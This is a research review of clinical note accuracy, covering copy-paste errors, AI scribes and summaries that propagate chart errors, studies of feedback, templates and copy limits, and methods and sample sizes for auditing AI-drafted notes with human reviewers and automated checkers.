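An error in a signed note can reappear in the next AI summary as confirmed history. John Lee, an emergency physician, called this "laundered history" at the National Academies workshop in April 2026. At the same workshop, Yazdany described an error that could have spread this way. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If that had stayed in the signed note, later software would have found a clear, recent instruction that was wrong.

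Rewriting can also remove the clues that help people find a mistake. The man with chest pain had an ambiguous abbreviation in his record, and someone eventually worked out what it had meant. A program summarising his chart might well have replaced the abbreviation with "history of pulmonary embolism", and readers of the summary would have had no sign that the original was ambiguous.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors after the clinician signs the note. If a draft leaves out a patient's breathlessness, for example, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. They want studies to trace information from the visit through the draft and signed note into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. The studies would record whether anyone corrected an error and whether it affected care.

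Their letter contains no data, but such studies would also help with copied text. Grattan and colleagues found about three errors per note but did not track them afterward. Some may have disappeared the next day, and others may have lasted for the rest of the stay.

### Testing models on altered charts

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether language models repeat doubtful statements that another model has put in the chart. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public critical care database older than AI drafting. The models read each patient's notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

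For each record, the researchers picked a diagnosis that didn't appear in it. An AI model created a control version by rewording one passage without changing its meaning. The model then created a second version by adding the diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility. The researchers counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the second version but not in the summary of the control.

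They did this with "related" diagnoses, which often occur alongside the patient's main illness, and with "unrelated" ones, which rarely do. An AI model also rated the accuracy of each reader's summaries of the original records from 1 to 5:

| Model that wrote the summary | Related diagnosis repeated | Unrelated diagnosis repeated | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
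| Gemma-4-26B | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the planted diagnoses most often, perhaps because they included more of what was in the chart, errors and all. Longer insertions also seemed to spread more. Gemma-4-26B repeated insertions about half as often when a different model wrote them and typically added five or six words instead of 16.

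The models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and stated it as a fact in at most 0.6% of cases. In a sense this followed their instructions, which were to preserve the uncertainty in the notes. A doctor who read the same chart might also have repeated the diagnosis, but Liu and colleagues had no doctors do the task, so the experiment can't show whether software spreads such statements more than people do.

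A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those had spread to the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers chose a sample in which half of the diagnoses had spread, so seven out of 14 isn't a typical rate. The summaries' overall quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would probably miss the problem.

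In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues padded records with AI summaries of the chart so far, text copied from earlier notes, or standard template wording, keeping the length and placement the same. When padding made up half of the record, Gemma-4-26B's summaries were rated 0.47 points lower for accuracy with AI summaries as the padding than with copied text. Having an AI model reword the copied text made almost no difference, so the lower rating was due to the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording.

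This effect was modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The later summaries became longer and included more claims that were missing from the doctor's own version, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. Some of the extra claims may have been true details that the doctor had left out, so the effect doesn't mean that the AI notes led to many false statements.

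The inserted AI notes summarised only the original notes, so the experiment couldn't show whether errors build up over several rounds of summarising. The researchers tested only open-weight models that they could run on their own computers, and hospitals may use stronger ones.

Repeated text by itself may not hurt current models' performance much. Cahoon and colleagues wrote a program that removes templated text and repeated copies, and it cut the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. They tested models on full and shortened notes from four other groups of patients. The models extracted facts and predicted outcomes such as readmission about equally well from both, with differences of at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Older programs that looked for patterns in word counts were more sensitive to repetition, as Cohen and colleagues found.

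Cahoon and colleagues didn't test whether the repeated text was true, but their program could help with outdated text because it keeps the first copy of a repeated passage and deletes the later ones. In the injured motorcyclist's chart, it would probably have left one examination with its original date, and a reader on day 10 could have seen that the team had written nothing new about his legs since then. But the program also deletes repeated statements that a doctor had rechecked.

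### Do AI scribes make notes longer or reduce copying?

Yazdany reported that the average progress note at UCSF grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%, but the slides give no dates or comparison group. Outpatient notes in Epic had already grown by 8% between 2020 and 2023, so some of the increase might have happened without AI scribes.

Yazdany's own notes suggest that the extra text may go into the history, while the plan may lose some of its reasoning. In one example from before the AI scribe, the history was three short lines, while an AI-drafted history ran to several paragraphs. Yazdany's earlier plan explained why she wanted to reduce a patient's steroids and what to do if the swelling came back, but the AI version mostly listed drugs and doses. These are only examples, but a later doctor who inherits a plan without the reasons can't easily tell when it no longer makes sense.

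Emergency notes, by contrast, were shorter with an AI scribe in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 100 clinicians. They averaged 9,442 characters, while other notes averaged 11,087. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and for factors such as the patient's age, urgency and number of diagnoses reduced the gap to 690 characters. More than half of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect who used the software and for which patients.

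No published study seems to have measured how much of the same clinicians' notes was copied before and after they got an AI scribe. In the closest evidence, Kashiouris and colleagues studied 14 emergency departments and found that copied content was about half as common in notes written with a scribe, but clinicians chose when to use it.

Hospitals that use Epic could make the comparison from their logs. They would need to treat AI text as a separate category and check what the software had read. If an AI scribe takes an outdated drug entry from an old note and puts it in a new sentence, the share of text counted as copied will fall even though the error has spread.

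## Which interventions have made clinicians' notes more accurate?

Researchers have learned little about how to make notes more accurate, mainly because most of them measured something else. In one study that compared notes with secret recordings, feedback to clinicians reduced false entries from 18% to 16% of the items checked. Redesigned templates, limits on copying and ordinary audits have been associated with notes that were shorter, better rated or more complete, but such notes can still be false. For example, Dr Lind's April note would still be wrong if she deleted half of the March text but left in the lisinopril.

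### Feedback based on secret recordings

In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients to 59 physicians and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. The actors secretly recorded their 217 visits. After the first two visits, each clinician received a report on how often they had done the expected tasks, such as screening for depression, and how well their notes matched the recordings. A physician also coached them by phone. Two more actors then visited each clinician.

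Clinicians documented 18% of the tasks without doing them before the feedback, and 16% afterwards. The share of tasks they did but left out of the note didn't change significantly.

The researchers also report an odds ratio of 0.74, which makes the improvement sound larger. That figure compares false entries with correct ones, and correct entries probably rose because clinicians completed more of the expected tasks (56%, up from 46%). The researchers found no significant drop in false entries in any of the six groups of tasks they analyzed separately.

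Feedback can make notes more accurate by getting clinicians to do what their notes already say they did. If a clinician's template always records advice on stopping smoking, the entry is false whenever the clinician doesn't give that advice. Deleting the entry would correct the note, but giving the advice is better for patients. In this study, clinicians gave evidence-based advice 58% of the time after feedback, compared with 24% before.

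The study had comparison practices for insurance claims but not for notes, so something other than the feedback may explain the two-point drop. The clinicians knew that actors were coming, and by the third visit they knew what kinds of tasks the researchers were checking. Nobody examined their notes after the last visits, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. The researchers put the cost of two extra visits with feedback and coaching at about $700 per clinician, before overheads.

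A small effect fits earlier research on audit and feedback, which means measuring clinicians' work against a standard and telling them the result. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Both found small but often statistically reliable improvements in how well professionals met standards. The gains were larger when people started at a low level and when the feedback included specific suggestions. This research covers professional practice in general, so it doesn't show how much feedback improves the accuracy of notes.

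If poor performers gain most, hospitals might do well to start with the heaviest copiers. In the Veterans Affairs study of copied examinations, 4.2% of note authors did more than 80% of the copying, according to *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017). The Veterans Affairs study is about two decades old, though, and copying is now much more widespread.

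### Audits that check whether a box is filled

Many hospital audits check only whether a note contains the required items. In *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* (2024), a neonatal unit introduced a standard template and gave staff regular feedback. Compliance with seven key points rose from 35% in early 2022 to 81% in the third audit round. The researchers conclude that standard templates reduce inaccurate documentation, but their figures measure compliance, and a note can comply even when an entry in it is false.

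Other audits also measured completeness rather than accuracy. *Improving Operative Note Documentation Through a Two-Cycle Clinical Audit* (2026) covers 500 operative notes at a Sudanese hospital that uses paper records. Documentation improved after low-cost teaching, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not assess clinical accuracy. *Evaluating the Correct Documentation of Physician Details and Time* (Al-Wizni, 2025) checked surgical ward notes at an English hospital for the date, time, and the clinician's name, signature and registration number. Those details help a reader identify who wrote a note, but they don't show whether the surgeon examined the patient.

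These audits can at least show that a change in habits lasts. *Approaching quality improvement at scale* reports on a network of Kenyan hospitals that received an audit report every three months. Their use of a standard admission form for children rose from a median of 54% to 99% by the 34th month. Few studies of documentation follow clinicians for that long, but using the form is again only a first step towards filling it in correctly.

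Auditing notes for completeness could even make them less accurate, because the quickest way to fill a required field is with a template, whether or not anyone did the examination. When Beaumont Hospital moved from paper to electronic notes, omissions fell but inaccurate findings rose. An audit that checked only for missing findings would have shown an improvement.

The 2018 systematic review *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* describes audit and feedback, reminders and templates as "potentially promising" and calls for more research. That description still seems fair.

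### Templates that made notes shorter

*A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to reduce note bloat. Interns (first-year residents) at four American teaching hospitals attended a lecture on documentation and could then choose to use a new progress note template. This template inserted little data automatically, whereas most templates pull in as much as they can. For laboratory results, it inserted a sentence stating that the intern had reviewed the day's results, followed by a space to type the ones that mattered, instead of the full list.

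The researchers compared 200 notes written before the change with 199 written after it. Average length fell from 361 lines to 265, and interns signed their notes about 75 minutes earlier in the day. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29% to 63%. Scores rose on all nine PDQI-9 items, and the total went from about 33 to 36 out of 45.

The accuracy score rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5. The graders could open the patient's record, so their scores deserve more weight than scores from graders who see only the note. But they were faculty members involved in the project, and they knew which notes were written after the change. Their agreement on the total score was also low, at 0.14 on a scale where 1 means all the variation comes from real differences between notes.

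The results also varied widely between hospitals:

| Hospital | Later notes that used the template | PDQI-9 items that improved |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 92% | 9 of 9 |
| University of California, Los Angeles | 90% | 9 of 9 |
| University of Iowa | 79% | 0 of 9 |
| University of California, San Diego | 21% | 2 of 9 |

If the template itself had produced the higher scores, Iowa should have done nearly as well as the first two hospitals. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the template suited UCSF and Los Angeles better because people there had designed it, or that some lectures were better than others. The grading may also explain part of the difference. Each hospital's faculty graded its own notes, so faculty at UCSF and Los Angeles were judging notes written with their colleagues' template.

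The earlier notes were written in autumn and the later ones the following spring, so the interns had several more months of practice. Among the spring notes, those that used the template were about a quarter shorter and scored higher than those that didn't. Practice is therefore less likely to explain the whole change, although the interns who chose the template may have been more careful than the others.

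With the lecture and template, the share of notes that graders thought an intern had copied from another physician fell from 14% to 5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A smaller study also found tidier notes but continued copying. In *The Effectiveness of a Bundled Intervention to Improve Resident Progress Notes*, Dean, Eickhoff and Bakel (2015) gave paediatric interns in Wisconsin guidelines, a template and a class. They compared 25 notes from August 2010 with 25 that a new group of interns wrote a year later. The share of notes with an uncluttered section for vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, rose from 4% to 84%. But the share with a newly written assessment fell from 48% to 28%, and the share with a newly written examination from 80% to 68%. With so few notes, both declines could be due to chance.

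Dean and colleagues had much better agreement between their raters, at 0.96 on the same kind of scale. They asked simple questions that even non-clinicians could answer, such as whether a section was cluttered. Clutter is evidently much easier to measure consistently than quality, and both are easier to measure than accuracy, which requires the rater to find out what happened.

*Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, a study with a control group, found no improvement in ratings. It compared 100 notes that doctors had produced by voice with 100 ordinary ones, and the average accuracy score was 3.52 in both groups. The study tested dictation, not a template, so it doesn't contradict Kahn's result, but it shows why a control group is useful.

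According to *Education Research* (2025), UCSF offered its neurology residents $400 each if they used standard templates in at least 70% of the relevant visits. The organisers chose that target because they didn't know whether the templates would improve documentation.

The details of a template matter. In the Oregon intensive care unit, residents' notes contained more templated text on busy days and were also longer, the opposite of what Kahn found. Grattan and colleagues attribute the difference to Kahn's template, which limited automatic text, and to the training that came with it.

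Kahn's template also ended with a checklist of things doctors often forget, and the share of notes that mentioned a discharge plan or similar goal rose from 47% to 78%. But a checklist works as a reminder only if the doctor fills it in from scratch each day. In Oregon, 86 of the 521 errors were in copied text from a daily safety checklist.

### Refusing to save a repetitive note

*Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei introduced in July 2016. Under the rule, the computer would not save a progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier documents.

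The researchers compared the six months before the rule with the following two and a half years, which they divided into three periods according to how copying changed:

| Period | Copying | Readmissions within 14 days for the same disease | Discharge summaries finished within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016, before the rule | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
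| June to September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| September 2017 to December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

The drop in copying seems real and lasted more than two years, although copying was already falling before the rule, while the hospital was preparing staff for it. Doctors finished fewer discharge summaries on time at first, but the on-time rate later mostly recovered.

It is harder to believe that the rule caused readmissions to fall by more than three quarters, which is a huge change to expect from a restriction on how doctors write notes. The timing doesn't fit well either, because readmissions were far lower in the summer of 2017 than in the previous period, even though copying was rising by 2.8 percentage points a month. The hospital also introduced electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017, and there was no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without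 the rule. Deaths and length of stay hardly changed.

In a Taipei study, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between copying and readmissions a month later. But any two things that fall over the same three years tend to be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Grattan and colleagues write that banning copy-paste "has been shown to reduce hospital readmissions", which is a stronger claim than the study can support.

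The researchers didn't assess accuracy, and a limit on similarity could improve or reduce it. Doctors who have to rewrite yesterday's plan may notice that it is out of date, or they may just reword it enough to meet the limit. The rule also applies equally to true and false repetitions. More than 80% of Dr Lind's two-sentence April note repeated the March one, so such a rule would probably have blocked it even though she had updated the number of pillows.

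Other hospitals rely on people to enforce their policies. NDA Journal (2024) reports that Geisinger Health in Pennsylvania regularly monitors copying and includes it in physicians' professional evaluations. At another hospital, an official named Gore meets privately with doctors who break the rules. "We wanted our policy to have teeth," said Gore, though the hospital has disciplined only one person. An auditor at a large group practice, assessing her own work, says the practice has very few copying problems because she works closely with the doctors, according to an article on the website of *The Hospitalist*, a magazine for hospital doctors.

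Corby and colleagues concluded from interviews in Oregon that one policy for a whole health system would be hard to write, because specialties use copying so differently. Most clinicians there had learned the copying tools from colleagues rather than in formal training. Residents told some medical students to start using the tools, while senior doctors told them not to.

### Practice with planted errors

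Simulation solves one of the main problems in studying accuracy, because the researchers decide in advance what is wrong with the chart. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Simulation* (2016), March, Scholl and colleagues gave 31 interns in Oregon the record of an invented patient with pneumonia and asked them to write a progress note. The five-day record contained several safety problems. One was that the patient had no active order for a drug to prevent clots, similar to the real case of the missing heparin.

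On average, the interns recognised 47% of the problems, and every intern missed at least one. Only 14 of the 31 noticed that the bacteria were resistant to the antibiotic the patient was taking. Nearly half of the notes contained a section of the plan copied unchanged, and 12 notes omitted problems from the previous day's list.

The interns had three months' experience and a day and a half of training in the record system, which evidently was not enough. March and colleagues measured performance only once, so they didn't test whether the exercise itself improved later notes.

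An earlier study by the same research group did test training. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014) created two intensive care cases with 14 problems each. Trainees had ten minutes to read a case before presenting it aloud. An instructor then immediately went through what they had missed and showed them where to find it. Twenty-five trainees later did the other case, most of them more than four weeks after the first.

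The trainees' recognition rate for the planted problems rose from about 40% to 63%. General experience probably doesn't explain all of that rise, because even fellows, the most senior trainees, recognised only 49% on their first attempt. But the trainees may have learned what sort of problem the researchers tended to plant, since some themes, such as wrong antibiotic doses, appeared in both cases. Recognition of wrong doses rose from 21% to 48%.

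This is one of the larger improvements in any of these studies, but it is an improvement in reading charts rather than writing notes. A resident who spots a wrong dose and mentions it on the ward round could still leave the old dose in a copied plan. The obvious next step would be to give trainees Stephenson's training and then score their written notes as March's team did.

Other simulations have had different aims. In *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp*, Miller, Scholl and colleagues (2021) trained 72 interns and studied how they gathered data and whether they liked the exercise. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool* (2025), a review of training for residents, found only four studies that used simulated records, one of which taught residents to choose the right diagnosis codes.

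### Showing which text is old

In 2015, the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety brought together clinicians, software vendors and safety experts to work on copy-paste. Tsou and colleagues set out its four recommendations. Record systems should make copied text easy to identify and show where it came from, and hospitals should train their staff and regularly monitor copying. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, repeated this advice in *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* and added that hospitals should evaluate the accuracy of clinicians' records.

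The recommendations came largely from expert judgement. The group reviewed 51 publications and 12 reported incidents, listed possible solutions and ranked them by feasibility, importance and likely impact. A US government report from around that time found that only 24% of organisations had a policy on copy-paste.

Three studies have tested parts of the Partnership's advice, two of them using notes written before its group first met. Kahn's and Dean's teams taught interns about documentation, and the Taipei hospital monitored copying. None of the studies tested all of the advice or checked notes against independent evidence of what had happened to the patient.

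The evidence on marking text is about reading speed. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites a study of a prototype that showed new information in a different colour. Clinicians read the notes faster and navigated them more easily. They may also have understood the patient's condition better, which is different from finding errors in the notes.

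Marking the new text could make some errors harder to find. If Marsh's April note still lists lisinopril, that line is old, so it would be uncoloured and a hurried reader would be more likely to skip it. Marking the copied text would draw attention to that line. This is probably more useful to an author who is about to sign, though neither kind of marking can show Dr Lind that she has forgotten the dizziness.

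Software also has trouble identifying new information. In the same paper, the best program found 87% of the new statements in hospital notes, but 38% of the statements it marked as new were not. Four medical students who did the marking by hand also had difficulty, agreeing with each other only 68% of the time. Epic's log avoids much of this problem for copied text.

Making such a display available is clearly not enough to prevent errors. Epic can highlight copied text, as it did for the reviewer in the Oregon study, but the residents there had still left errors in the text they copied. It's unclear whether they had ever turned the highlighting on. A trial could turn it on for half of a hospital's residents just before they sign their notes, then compare both groups' notes with the medication record.

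### Asking patients to correct their notes

Patients can supply evidence that no program or auditor has. Marsh knows that he stopped lisinopril, so if he read the April note, he could tell the clinic that its medication list was wrong. In Bell's survey, about one in five patients who had read their notes reported finding a mistake, but the survey did not measure whether anyone corrected those mistakes.

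For the record to improve, a patient has to report the mistake, and someone at the clinic has to agree and change the note. The correction also has to reach any copies. If a colleague had already pasted Dr Lind's drug list into a letter or another note, fixing the April note wouldn't change those copies, and the lisinopril could reappear the next time somebody copied from them. A useful study would therefore invite only some patients to review their notes, check both groups' drug lists against pharmacy records, and repeat the check several months later.

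## How should notes drafted by AI be audited?

The most informative audit compares a random sample of AI drafts, and the notes clinicians signed, with recordings of the visits. Planting known errors in drafts can then show how many of those errors clinicians catch. Both methods are slow, so most hospitals will probably rely on user reports and automated checkers, which take less work but miss a lot. No study seems to have shown that any audit of AI drafts reduces errors in signed notes. Even feedback based on secret recordings cut false entries by only two percentage points in notes written without AI.

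| Audit method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rate their own drafts | Errors they notice | Errors they overlook |
| An independent reader uses the recording | Errors in drafts and signed notes | Anything nobody said aloud |
| Researchers plant errors in drafts | The catch rate | How often real errors occur |
| An auditor checks unedited notes | Errors that clinicians signed without any change | Errors left in edited notes |
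| Users report problems | Kinds of error that need investigating | How common those errors are |
| Software checks every draft | Statements that the evidence doesn't support | Most omissions |

### What clinicians notice and report

Clinicians can rate their own drafts quickly. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form that Taylor's team designed. But the form defined an omission as something the physician would have included when writing without the AI scribe, so if Dr Lind had forgotten Marsh's dizziness, she wouldn't have counted it as missing. Clinicians' ratings can therefore reveal a problem with the drafts but can't show that the drafts are safe.

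Voluntary reports are even patchier. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that UCSF physicians sent through the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93%). Of the 470 physicians, 415 wrote no comments and one wrote 151.

The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety. Of the other 390, the largest group (72) concerned medications, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist sent so many comments. A group's size is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

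If UCSF's drafts contained errors as often as those in the Davis pilot, about 16,000 of these visits would have had one, and physicians reported fewer than 3% of them. The comparison is very rough, but it shows that a low number of reports is weak evidence that drafts contain few errors. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians may also miss the error.

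User reports are more useful when someone investigates them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the makers of Hyperscribe, an AI tool built into a record system, linked each of 107 user comments to an investigation record. After one investigation, they changed the software's instructions so that it would distinguish past from current medication orders. In another, they looked into why one patient's data had appeared in a different patient's record, but the cause was unclear. An auditor checking a random sample of a few hundred notes could easily miss such a rare error.

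Following up on what monitoring finds takes staff. Yazdany said at the National Academies workshop that UCSF is building language models to pick out critical safety events from its physicians' comments. Lee warned the same audience that monitoring often produces "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

### Comparing notes with the recording

An independent reader with a recording of the visit can find errors that the clinician overlooked. Ideally, the reader doesn't know which product wrote the draft or which version the clinician signed. The recording can't verify everything in the note, such as an examination finding that the clinician never said aloud.

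A note by another clinician is a poor reference standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their study of 565 AI notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use to score AI drafts. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these discrepancies were probably reasonable omissions, since a concise note can leave out much of the conversation. But an AI draft that correctly included an omitted fact could lose marks for not matching the clinician's note.

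Transcripts contain errors too. Aslim and colleagues report that in Abridge's own tests, its speech recognition had a word error rate of 12.7% and captured 97.0% of medical terms. A draft could match the transcript and still name the wrong drug, so the reader should listen to the audio at least for drug names, doses and words like "no" and "not".

*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) suggests auditing each stage of the software in turn. The auditor would first measure speech recognition errors for different languages, accents and dialects, then check whether the software attributed statements to the right speaker, then look for omissions in the note. This would help to explain errors as well as count them. For example, if the draft says that Marsh takes losartan twice a day, the software may have transcribed Dr Lind incorrectly or written the wrong thing from a correct transcript.

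Such audits seem to be rare outside research. Ekstrom reviewed six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found none that systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story. Most measured time and satisfaction. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations and was the only reviewer. Some hospitals may also have done unpublished audits.

Auditors also have to check notes within 30 days where recordings are kept only that long, as at the network Aslim's team studied. If Marsh falls in May and complains in July, nobody will be able to check the April note against what he said. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but a hospital could ask patients for consent to keep a small random sample for longer.

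### Why quality scores are a poor substitute

Many evaluations use PDQI-9 scores because rating a note is much faster than listening to a visit. Weiner and colleagues describe the scale as valid and highly reliable, but in the emergency department study that Fox and colleagues cite, two raters' scores were almost unrelated, and when all nine raters scored the same four notes, they hardly agreed on any of them. One rater gave every note 4 out of 5 for accuracy, saying it was impossible to judge without having been at the visit.

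Asking the raters a simpler question, whether each note left anything out, didn't help much. They agreed on 55% of the notes, but they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, since they reported omissions in about 43%. They had no training in the scale and saw only one visit's note, so better preparation might have improved agreement.

High agreement between evaluators can also be misleading. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators gave scores within one point of each other at least 96% of the time on every item, yet their reliability ranged from −0.07 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. The evaluators probably gave nearly every note similar marks, so they agreed on the overall quality of the notes but not on which ones were worse, which is what an auditor looking for the few dangerous notes needs to know.

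*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of residents gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Auditors would probably do better to count specific errors and grade them against written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without definitions, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With written definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details. Two clinicians later used the definitions to grade 32 errors. They matched the original grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

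### Planted errors and unedited notes

With planted errors, the auditor knows in advance what the clinician ought to find, as in Biro's study of AI-drafted messages.

Omissions are hard to plant because notes often repeat the same fact. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If an auditor deletes Marsh's dizziness from the history but the plan still includes "halve furosemide because of dizziness", Dr Lind could reasonably leave the note unchanged.

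Besides correcting whatever clinicians missed, an auditor in a working clinic would need their agreement beforehand, which might make them more careful than usual.

Checking unedited notes is easier to arrange. Taylor's team recommends tracking whether their share rises. An auditor could also compare a sample of unedited notes with their recordings. If doctors read drafts carefully and leave only accurate ones unedited, those notes should contain far fewer serious errors than drafts in general. If the two error rates are about the same, accuracy had little to do with which drafts doctors left unedited. The Davis pilot's 143 unedited notes would contain about eight serious errors at the pilot's overall rate.

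The auditor should compare notes from similar visits, because a simple visit may produce both fewer errors and fewer edits. The auditor should also check edited notes, since a doctor can fix the spelling of a drug and overlook a wrong dose.

### How many notes does an audit need?

A small audit can say very little about serious errors, because they are fairly rare. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had one. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs this many notes:

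n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a share of 5.3% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.053 × 0.947 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 480

The auditor could then say that the true share was probably between 3.3% and 7.3%.

Showing an improvement takes more notes. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new version of the software halves the share of drafts with a serious error, from 5.3% (*p₁*) to 2.65% (*p₂*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs:

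n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n per group = 7.84 × (0.0502 + 0.0258) ÷ 0.0265² ≈ 850

That means 850 drafts from the old version and 850 from the new one. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the audit will take nearly 570 hours.

The formulas hold for independent notes, but notes from the same doctor tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of notes per doctor and *ρ* measures how similar one doctor's notes are. With 20 notes per doctor and a *ρ* of 0.05, the audit needs almost twice as many notes, about 1,660 per group. It needs fewer notes in total if it takes only a few from each of many doctors.

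The auditor has to check the signed note to see which errors reached the record, and the draft to see why the accuracy of signed notes changed. If doctors catch 30% of the serious errors in the Davis drafts, 3.7% of signed notes still have one. If that share later falls by half, the software may have improved or the doctors may be catching more, and the auditor needs the drafts to tell which. The auditor should also trace each error from draft to signed note instead of subtracting totals, because doctors can add errors when they edit.

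Serious errors are rarer in signed notes, so an audit of them needs more notes. Detecting a fall from 3.7% to 1.85% takes about 1,230 notes per group.

Even comparing 850 drafts with their signed versions would give only a rough catch rate, because the drafts would contain about 45 serious errors. If doctors had corrected 15 of those, the catch rate would be 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 48%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 27% to 40%. A hospital would therefore learn more about how well its doctors review drafts from planted errors than from a larger sample of ordinary notes.

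### What automated checkers find

Software can check every note, which no human auditor would have time to do. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that splits a text into separate statements and looks up related facts in the patient's record. It then uses a language model to check whether those facts support each statement. The researchers tested the program on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. For comparison, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took them 1,618 hours.

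On summaries written by AI, the program agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences. Fox and colleagues report 93.2% for the version published later. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of these sentences, but the comparison favors the program because a consensus of several clinicians varies less than one clinician's opinion.

The record supported most of the sentences in the AI summaries, so a checker could score well overall and still be poor at spotting unsupported ones. Clinicians found those hard too, agreeing with each other only about a third of the time on statements that at least one of them had called unsupported. That figure is low partly because it leaves out statements they all agreed were supported, but it still suggests that a second human reader wouldn't settle every case.

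A checker that compares drafts about new visits with only the old record could do harm. Suppose Dr Lind's April draft correctly records that Marsh has stopped lisinopril. The checker might flag this because the March note lists lisinopril as a current medication. If the draft wrongly recorded that he takes it daily, the checker would find support for the error. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats copied mistakes in the record as true and can't detect omissions.

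Most checkers fail to catch omissions even when they have the transcript. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one fact removed or one statement added or changed. They had eight versions of an AI judge score the notes and counted how often the flawed copy scored lower, with ties counting as half.

The judges ranked the notes correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (guessing would get 50%). A real audit is harder because there is no complete copy for comparison. When the judges saw one note at a time, none could reliably detect omissions without a great many false alarms. A judge from another developer found about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, so the result depends partly on the model.

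Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to check. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This method caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single request caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Suppose 180 of 1,000 drafts have an omission, the share that physicians reported in the Davis pilot. The single-request version would flag about 66 of them and miss the other 114, and it would also flag 51 complete drafts. The numbers would differ in practice because the settings that worked on the test notes didn't carry over to notes from real products. A hospital would have to adjust the checker on its own notes first.

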